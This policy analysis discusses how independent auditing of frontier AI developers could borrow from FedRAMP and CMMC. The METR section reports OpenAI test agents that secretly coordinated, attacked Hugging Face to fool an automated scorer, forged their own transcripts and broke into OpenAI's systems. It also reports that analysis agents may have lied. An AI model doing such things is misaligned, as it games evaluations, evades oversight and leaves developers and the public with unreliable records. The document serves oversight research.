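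Two former officials told Burke that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think the White House connection could bring the office more influence and perhaps more money.

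Burke also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress began asking why. CAISI still publishes some guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on CAISI's draft practices for evaluating "uplift", which is how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons depends on uplift, so the draft could eventually give assessors part of the common standard they lack.

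### What METR received from OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details what they received and found.

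The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of a message board that the agents had secretly used. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it.

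Some agents also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts. METR found small-scale fakes in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. CMMC assessors rarely face this problem, because firewalls do not forge their own logs, and CMMC's digital fingerprints would not catch such fakes.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behavior, whether the planned fixes would prevent a repeat, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR could therefore explain much of what the agents did but could not tell a government customer whether OpenAI had solved the problem.

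METR wants future investigations to also look for the root cause in a model's training and judge the developer's countermeasures, according to The Decoder. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation gives the public basic facts sooner.

OpenAI's choice of evidence mattered too. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR objected that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and estimated from the results that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check is a good example of the verification that ISO/IEC 17020 requires of inspection bodies.

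The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that its analysis agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and it could not rule out that they had lied. Under the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an accredited firm would have to ensure that such a tool was suitable. METR might have struggled to do so, but it says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

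OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, apart from the removals it marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR took no payment, so it avoided the usual conflict between an assessor and a paying client. But it needs developers to keep inviting it, which can give even an unpaid reviewer a reason to be lenient. METR acknowledged that worries about discouraging future invitations had affected some decisions during drafting, though it stands by its findings.

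METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Paying for that much model use in 25 investigations would take CAISI's entire annual budget, leaving nothing for staff. Developers may therefore have to cover much of the computing cost of outside review, whoever carries it out.

### The June executive order

The federal government's most formal review process covers only AI models' hacking ability. President Trump signed the order behind it, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. He had pulled an earlier draft in May, partly because he thought its review period was too long, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, described the signed text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22.

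Under the order printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

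The government does the reviewing, and the order gives no role to accredited private firms. The order also rules out using the process to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. A developer can decline to take part, or release a model that worries the reviewers, without violating the order.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow this voluntary process. A developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon, for example, might not want to refuse a request from the NSA.

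Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the detailed framework in early August. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The classified tests need to stay secret, but publishing the general procedure would help buyers understand what a completed review means.

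### The White House accord

On September 29, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised independent audits, stronger internal controls and a board committee to review their progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

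The companies later agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed in December. By December 31, 2026, each of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

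An auditor could therefore start work a month before its client has settled the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. The listed commitments also set no qualifications for auditors and name no accreditor, and each company hires its own auditor. A company could satisfy the December commitment by hiring either a rigorous evaluator or a consulting firm that has never tested a frontier model.

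The task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter on October 15. According to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), this started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI, ending around February 12, 2027. One of the task force's leaders is building a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws at its first meeting.

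Congress seems unlikely to fill the gap soon. Duball reported that it was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the ideas in an earlier House report on AI were obsolete because of technological progress.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, is much more detailed than the accord. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

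| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one system, the ability to turn some filters off, and limited internal information | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Partial access to models' inner workings, test logs, safety documents and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
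| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models' inner workings and authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet |

The dates are the proposal's January estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

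Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for almost a year on its contractor platforms, and this case shows how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor might test the filters on Anthropic's main public product and correctly find that they worked, but could easily miss the contractors' separate route to the model.

At AAL-2, the auditor would look at the company more broadly, interviewing staff in different departments, repeating a sample of the company's tests and comparing written policy with actual practice. Someone might mention the contractor platforms in an interview, or the auditor might notice them in the records. But AAL-2 still relies on the company to some extent, and an auditor could overlook a system that nobody there considered a risk.

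An AAL-3 auditor would stay for years, monitor the company more continuously and follow any lead it found. It would be much more likely to discover that the platforms existed and to check their settings. AAL-4 adds methods to catch a company that is actively hiding something. Brundage and colleagues compare the confidence it would give with the confidence countries need to verify a treaty.

The first two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud like that alleged in the Accenture case, where prosecutors say a manager hid security faults from assessors.

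METR's investigation is hard to place at a single level. METR had deep access to the agents' raw reasoning, but it spent only six days on site and relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted. It also investigated one incident, while an AAL audit would assess how well a company controls its risks.

The levels respond to what Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors", where an audit is right about one thing but misleading about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

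- **The auditor checks the wrong system.** The public product is safe, but an internal model has more permissions and fewer controls.
- **The system changes.** The company adds a tool or relaxes a filter after the test.
- **Safe parts combine badly.** A model refuses dangerous requests in a chat but causes harm when other software lets it take many steps on its own.
- **The weak point is somewhere else.** The public service is secure, but a thief can steal the model from the company's research network and run it without any safeguards.

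### Who would accredit and pay AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want AI evaluators to set up an accreditation program with tiers and specialty endorsements, so a firm might qualify to test for cyber risks but not biological ones. Private auditors, for-profit and nonprofit, would conduct the audits. A lead auditor could bring in subcontractors for skills it lacked.

They also propose a separate nonprofit to supervise the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit public companies in the United States. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

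Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay for audits, but call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, under their proposal, auditors would disclose financial ties and wait a set period before moving between industry and audit jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favorable auditor.

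An AAL finding would have no legal force by itself. Brundage and colleagues want agencies to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defense. They also want the government to require suppliers to carry insurance that covers AI risks. Insurers would then have a reason to want accurate audits, because they would have to pay for accidents. A 2024 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, had already drawn lessons for AI from federal cybersecurity procurement.

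The author list includes people from METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, which could all gain business from mandatory audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong. The Cyber AB had a similar interest when it defended outside assessment for CMMC. Not every author endorses every recommendation.

### SB 813 and narrower uses of outside review

Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have had a defense against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

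Legal protection could attract developers that would never volunteer for an audit. But it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to developers, because an easy certificate could save a company a large payout. If the certifier made a mistake, an injured person might go uncompensated because they could no longer win a lawsuit.

The Frontier Model Forum sees a narrower role for outside assessment, in which developers would decide when to bring in outsiders, either to add skills they lack or to confirm a surprising or borderline result. This would make good use of scarce experts, but a developer might not ask for a second opinion on a reassuring result that was wrong.

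### Government or private reviewers

Supporters of government review argue that officials should answer to the public, not to the companies they test. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Burke that she wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy in the public's interest. Burke compared AI with cars: government researchers crash them into walls, then share the data and set national standards.

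OpenAI has also argued for a larger government role. In June it called for a binding national framework that would require CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder. It also wanted whistleblower protections and independent audits, which would add private review to the government testing.

Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors because they want to stop companies from "grading their own homework" without relying entirely on the government to have enough expertise, staff and flexibility. CAISI's budget and turnover support their concern about government capacity. But private auditors may struggle to keep up too. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September that AI systems were changing faster than auditors' methods.

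Trump has defended leaving most of the job to the companies, partly because their models are complicated. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. METR's experience partly supports this argument, because its investigators needed OpenAI's help and had to rely on AI tools they did not fully trust. But they established in six days how hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack.

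METR's report also helped the public judge the reviewer, because it disclosed the limits on METR's access, the errors its analysis agents made and OpenAI's right to redact. Government reviewers could disclose the same kinds of information without revealing classified tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs solely because they trust institutions. The same standard should apply to the reviewers. Because CAISI withholds its test reports and the White House withholds its framework, outsiders have little evidence of how good the government's reviews are.

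## Which features of the two regimes would carry over to AI review?

Most of the FedRAMP and CMMC rules about who may act as an assessor would work for AI safety frameworks with small changes, but the rules about what a result means and how long it stays valid would need larger ones. Letting each company hire its own assessor is the feature most likely to fail, because there are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client would seriously hurt an assessor's business.

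Six developers are about to try that arrangement under the White House accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She is right that these rules are missing, though she could gain from stricter entry rules because she runs Schellman, a FedRAMP assessor that also sells AI assessments.

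### One review for all agencies

An AI safety framework suits shared review even better than a cloud service does. The framework covers the whole company, and the facts behind it, such as who approves a release or how the company guards its model weights, are the same for every customer.

Sharing would also save a lot of money. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at AAL-2 $1 million or more. Ten agencies that each commissioned an AAL-2 audit would spend at least $10 million to learn mostly the same things. The audits would also take up the time of scarce specialists, since probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI safety in January 2026.

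Reusing a review is less reliable when agencies use different versions or settings of a model. A research agency might get a version with the biological filters switched off, and another agency might let the model run commands on its network. A shared review therefore has to list the versions and settings it covers.

Reuse between FedRAMP and CMMC shows the problem with leaving it unclear when a review still applies. In a letter in its *Press Releases* (2026), the accreditation body The Cyber AB complains that a defense contractor must work out for itself whether its outside IT provider counts as a cloud service, and then whether the provider's FedRAMP listing is valid. An agency buying AI should not have to guess whether an earlier review covers a newer model.

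### Rules about the assessors

Before a firm can issue CMMC certificates, government assessors check the security of the firm's own network. These checks require a written security standard and enough government staff to apply it. AI review could use the same NIST requirements as CMMC, because a firm that stores working jailbreaks or the results of biological weapons tests also needs a secure network. Staffing would be easier because there would be fewer firms to check than in CMMC, which has over 110 assessment firms.

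A firm with a secure network may still be unable to test AI models. FedRAMP's practical exercise suggests a way to check whether it can. Government testers could give a candidate team a model and a set of company records with planted faults, such as a filter switched off for one group of users and a test that understates the model's abilities. A team that found only the disabled filter might be ready for compliance work but not for judging tests of a model's abilities.

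The ban on advising and assessing the same client would need to be broader for AI review. FedRAMP applies it to one service at a time, but a safety framework covers all of a developer's models, so a firm that advised on any part of it should not assess the company. The ban also depends on having enough experts without ties to developers, and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors. That is a reasonable compromise, though a subcontractor could have a lot of influence if nobody else on the team understood the test.

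FedRAMP's one-year probation period would be harder to copy. A cybersecurity firm can spend that year doing other assessments. AI assessors have some comparable work. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly testing. Such work would teach a firm to run an audit, but probably not to judge a test for weapons capability. A supervised first review, with government observers present and the results marked as provisional, would be better training.

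FedRAMP also requires a firm to complete two assessments every two years to keep its status. If six AI developers each had one review a year, the 12 reviews in two years would let at most six firms meet that requirement. Six firms might be enough, but the rule would leave no room for new ones.

A public register would carry over easily because it needs only accurate information and an office to run it. California is already creating a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The governor's office calls the new laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). A federal register could go further than FedRAMP's marketplace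 by keeping the records of firms that lost their status. Brundage and colleagues also want a public tracker to show each developer's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions.

Duties to report changes would carry over too, but someone would have to decide which changes must be reported. Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. A sensible list might include a more capable model, a weaker filter, a new tool, a new group of users and any amendment to the framework. If the list included every minor update, assessors could not keep up. The EU's Code of Practice has criteria for deciding when one model is "similarly safe" to another, which offer a starting point.

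### Accreditation without an agreed standard

ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation works best when competent inspectors would reach the same result. AI reviewers are often unlikely to do so without an agreed standard. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), there is little agreement even on the main risks and how they might arise.

An accreditor could still approve firms for specific kinds of work, beginning with compliance reviews. It would later approve firms to judge tests, separately for each subject, so a firm qualified in cybersecurity could not claim expertise in biology. Accreditation should probably not cover judgements about acceptable risk, since assessors have no authority to make them for the public.

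An accreditor could test whether a kind of work is ready for accreditation by giving two teams the same evidence and comparing their answers. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring such agreement to track audit quality. If two teams agreed on 95% of compliance questions but only 60% of questions about whether the tests were sound, accreditation would give a buyer much more reason to trust the compliance findings. High agreement wouldn't prove that both teams were right, since they might share a mistaken method.

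The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations formed in December 2025, already recommends a partial standard for assessors. The standard, AEF-1, covers matters such as conflicts of interest, access and limits on publication. An accreditor could require assessors to follow it while standards for developers are still being developed.

### Certificates and grades

A three-year CMMC certificate is based on the assumption that a contractor's network will stay much the same, or that the contractor will seek a new assessment after a significant change. AI developers change too quickly for this. At its recent pace, Anthropic would go through about 12 versions of its safety policy in three years.

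AI review would work better if findings expired separately rather than all at once. Brundage and colleagues propose checking things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. They also propose a separate review after a new model or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for changes in the system's behavior.

CMMC assessments give a pass-or-fail result because a contracting officer needs to know whether a company is eligible. A pass-or-fail result works when the requirements are clear and everyone knows how many gaps are acceptable. A single grade for an AI framework would hide too much, as METR's review of Anthropic's February report showed.

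AI assessors could keep pass-or-fail results for individual promises and write reasoned findings on everything else. The government would make the final decision about eligibility, as Schoemaker (2024) recommends in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* after studying federal cybersecurity contracts. He supports using outside auditors because agencies lack staff and skills.

A favorable report could still give buyers false assurance because, as Desai warns, they may mistake findings on a narrow set of risks for approval of the whole system. Weak audits can also change little in practice. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

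Clear reports would reduce this danger. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state what the auditor left out and why, how much confidence the audit supports, and any reservations. The auditor would assume the worst about anything a company refused to show without a good reason. These rules would help only if agencies read past the first page, and many agencies already struggle to read FedRAMP packages.

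### What an agency may presume

FedRAMP's presumption of adequacy depends on the level of harm that a review considered. For AI, it would have to depend on the type of finding, because two agencies can use the same model in very different ways:

| Finding in the shared review | Could another agency presume it is adequate? | What the agency should still check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its release process | Yes, until the process changes | Whether the finding is still current |
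| The developer protects its model weights from theft | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's systems | Its own security, if it hosts the model |
| The filters stop known jailbreaks | Only for the same model and settings | Whether its version has the same filters |
| The model can't carry out a serious cyberattack alone | Only with the same tools | What the model can do with the agency's tools |
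| The remaining risk is acceptable | No | Whether the benefits justify the risk of its own use |

Schoemaker objected that the White House's 2024 guidance on AI set the same minimum practices for a robotic sorting arm on an assembly line and a missile's targeting system. If both products used the same model, a shared review could describe that model but could not establish that both uses were safe.

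### Why company-chosen assessors may fail

When a company chooses its assessor, the assessor stays independent only if it can afford to lose the client. A busy CMMC firm can usually afford to lose one. The illustration below compares such a firm, with 30 clients paying $31,000 each, with AI assessors that divide six developers equally among themselves, assuming each developer buys one AAL-2 review a year for $1 million.

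| Arrangement | Clients per firm | Annual assessment income per firm | Share from one client |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CMMC firm | 30 | $930,000 | 3% |
| One AI firm reviews all six developers | 6 | $6 million | 17% |
| Three AI firms | 2 | $2 million | 50% |
| Six AI firms | 1 | $1 million | 100% |

According to Brundage and colleagues, rules in other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. In this example, even an AI assessor with no competitors would exceed both limits. More competition would make the problem worse by leaving each assessor with fewer clients. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of frontier developers may require a higher limit.

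Firms could reduce their dependence on frontier clients by doing other work. With two such clients paying $1 million each, a firm would need another $8 million in fees to keep each at 10% of its income. A large accounting or cybersecurity company could manage that easily, but a small group of AI specialists probably could not. The large company could hire the specialists as subcontractors, but the subcontractors might then soften their findings to keep the work.

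The best argument for letting developers choose their assessors is that a good assessor has a reputation to protect. An assessor that approved a disastrous model might never work again, and the developer's reputation would suffer too. But an assessor's leniency may not become public for years, while a developer can drop a strict assessor immediately. Careful assessors can also lose business to cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the accord, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who do not.

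A better approach is for someone other than the developer to assign and pay the assessor, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. A developer could then no longer threaten to hire a different auditor.

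If six developers each paid $1.2 million a year, the clearinghouse would have $7.2 million. It could spend $6 million on reviews and use the rest to pay a second firm to repeat about a fifth of the work. But a developer could leave an opt-in system after a bad report, so agencies would need to require participation in their contracts.

The federation partly justifies its plan by saying that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. The same influence could reach a federal clearinghouse. A public random draw would make it harder for an official to pick a friendly assessor, but the official could still accredit only friendly firms.

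Random assignment also works only if firms accept the jobs they are assigned. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a lawsuit could cost far more than its fee. They favor limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as injured people can still hold someone responsible.

### How many assessors AI review needs

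CMMC needed thousands of assessors because it was supposed to cover tens of thousands of companies. AI review would need far fewer. If six annual reviews each took ten people four months, the total would be 240 person-months, or 20 people working full-time for a year. Repeated checks and reviews of new models might raise that to 30 people.

Finding even 30 suitable people could be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that in January 2026 METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many other evaluators worked for governments. Training a hundred general firms would not solve this shortage, because the scarce people are those who can tell whether a dangerous or reassuring test result is believable.

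If one firm did every review, its blind spots would affect every developer, and the government could not easily suspend it. Three or four firms would allow some comparison and give the clearinghouse an alternative. Brundage and colleagues want a broader pool for similar reasons, and suggest recruiting academics who already have many of the technical skills.

Critics also worry that audits could entrench large AI companies. A $1 million review is a small expense for Google but might stop a startup from selling to the government. Desai says assurance also needs to be practical for smaller developers.

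The government could limit this harm by matching the review to the risk. CMMC made a similar change. According to Schoemaker, its original plan required outside audits for 221,286 companies, and a revision cut this to 78,085. A developer whose models are far from any dangerous threshold could assess itself, with occasional checks. Others could have an AAL-1 review, and the clearinghouse could base its fees on federal sales. But a small developer with a highly capable model should still get a full review, because a company's size doesn't limit the damage its model could do.

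### A review from start to finish

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkmoor, sells its L4 model to 12 federal agencies. A lead government office manages the review, and the clearinghouse can choose from three accredited assessors. The illustrative schedule below fits the several months Brundage and colleagues expect for AAL-2.

| Weeks | Who does the work | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Lead office | Checks that Larkmoor's framework covers everything the law and the contracts require |
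| 3–4 | Clearinghouse | Assigns and pays an assessor |
| 5–8 | Assessor | Agrees on access and writes a test plan |
| 9–16 | Assessor, specialists and government testers | Examine records, interview staff and test L4 |
| 17–20 | Assessor and Larkmoor | Correct factual errors and finish the report |
| 21–24 | A second assessor, then the lead office | Repeat some checks and decide which findings agencies may reuse |
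| From 25 | Each agency | Decides whether its own use is acceptable |

Larkmoor begins by listing all its models, including those it uses only internally, and every way people can access them. The lead office asks about a contractor platform missing from the list, and Larkmoor adds it.

One of the three accredited firms helped Larkmoor design its biological tests last year, so the clearinghouse draws the assessor from the other two. Before seeing any results, the assessor records how many times it will run each test and what result would cause concern, so neither side can change the standard later. Larkmoor also promises not to train its models on the assessor's questions.

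The assessor's own staff check the records and interview employees. A specialist subcontractor repeats some of Larkmoor's biological tests, and government testers handle questions that involve classified information. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) thinks outside help is especially useful in classified subjects because developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. It also considers outside review particularly valuable for models near a dangerous threshold and for new kinds of safeguards, so the specialists start with those.

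In week 11, Larkmoor announces that it will release a stronger model, L5, in week 15. The assessor adds L5 to the current review instead of starting again. The staff checking records continue, since the same rules and managers cover both models, and L5's release lets them watch an actual decision. The testing team finishes with L4 and then spends four extra weeks on L5, until week 20. The main report still comes out on time in week 24, and a supplement on L5 follows in week 28.

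Larkmoor can sell L5 to the public in week 15, because the review is not a license. Agencies can keep using L4 or try L5 for low-risk work on their own authority. They would wait 13 weeks after the release for the finished supplement, which is a long time in this industry. The lead office could shorten the wait to about six weeks by sending agencies the L5 test results in week 21, marked as preliminary. If Larkmoor released a major model every month, the assessor would fall behind, and agencies would have to rely more on automated monitoring and their own tests.

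A leak could help attackers and Larkmoor's competitors. The subcontractor therefore works at Larkmoor's offices, on monitored computers, and only a few people see the most dangerous results. The assessor reviews one of Larkmoor's competitors too, so it uses a separate team for each company. These precautions can't eliminate the risk, because people remember what they learn.

The report comes in three versions. The lead office and Larkmoor's board get the full text. Agencies get a version with the most sensitive details removed, and the public gets a summary that the assessor has confirmed is fair.

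The assessor finds that Larkmoor followed its release process but ran its biological filters on only 14 of 15 routes, missing the contractor platform. Larkmoor fixes the gap before the report comes out. The assessor also finds that the biological tests measure planning well but practical laboratory skill poorly. It gives no overall grade, and it warns that an AAL-2 review could miss a secret model or a determined effort to hide evidence.

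The main review costs $1 million, and the repeated checks add $200,000. If the work on L5 costs another $250,000, the total is $1.45 million, or about $121,000 for each of the 12 agencies. That is within the range most agencies reported to GAO for sponsoring a single cloud service, though here the developers' fees cover it.

The agencies then reach different decisions. A benefits agency that uses L4 to summarize letters accepts the shared findings and checks only its own privacy settings. A cybersecurity agency wants to give L5 tools to run commands on its network, so it spends another month testing the model with those tools. A research laboratory asks for L5 without the biological filters. The lead office tells the laboratory that the findings on the filters do not apply to that version, and government testers begin a separate review.
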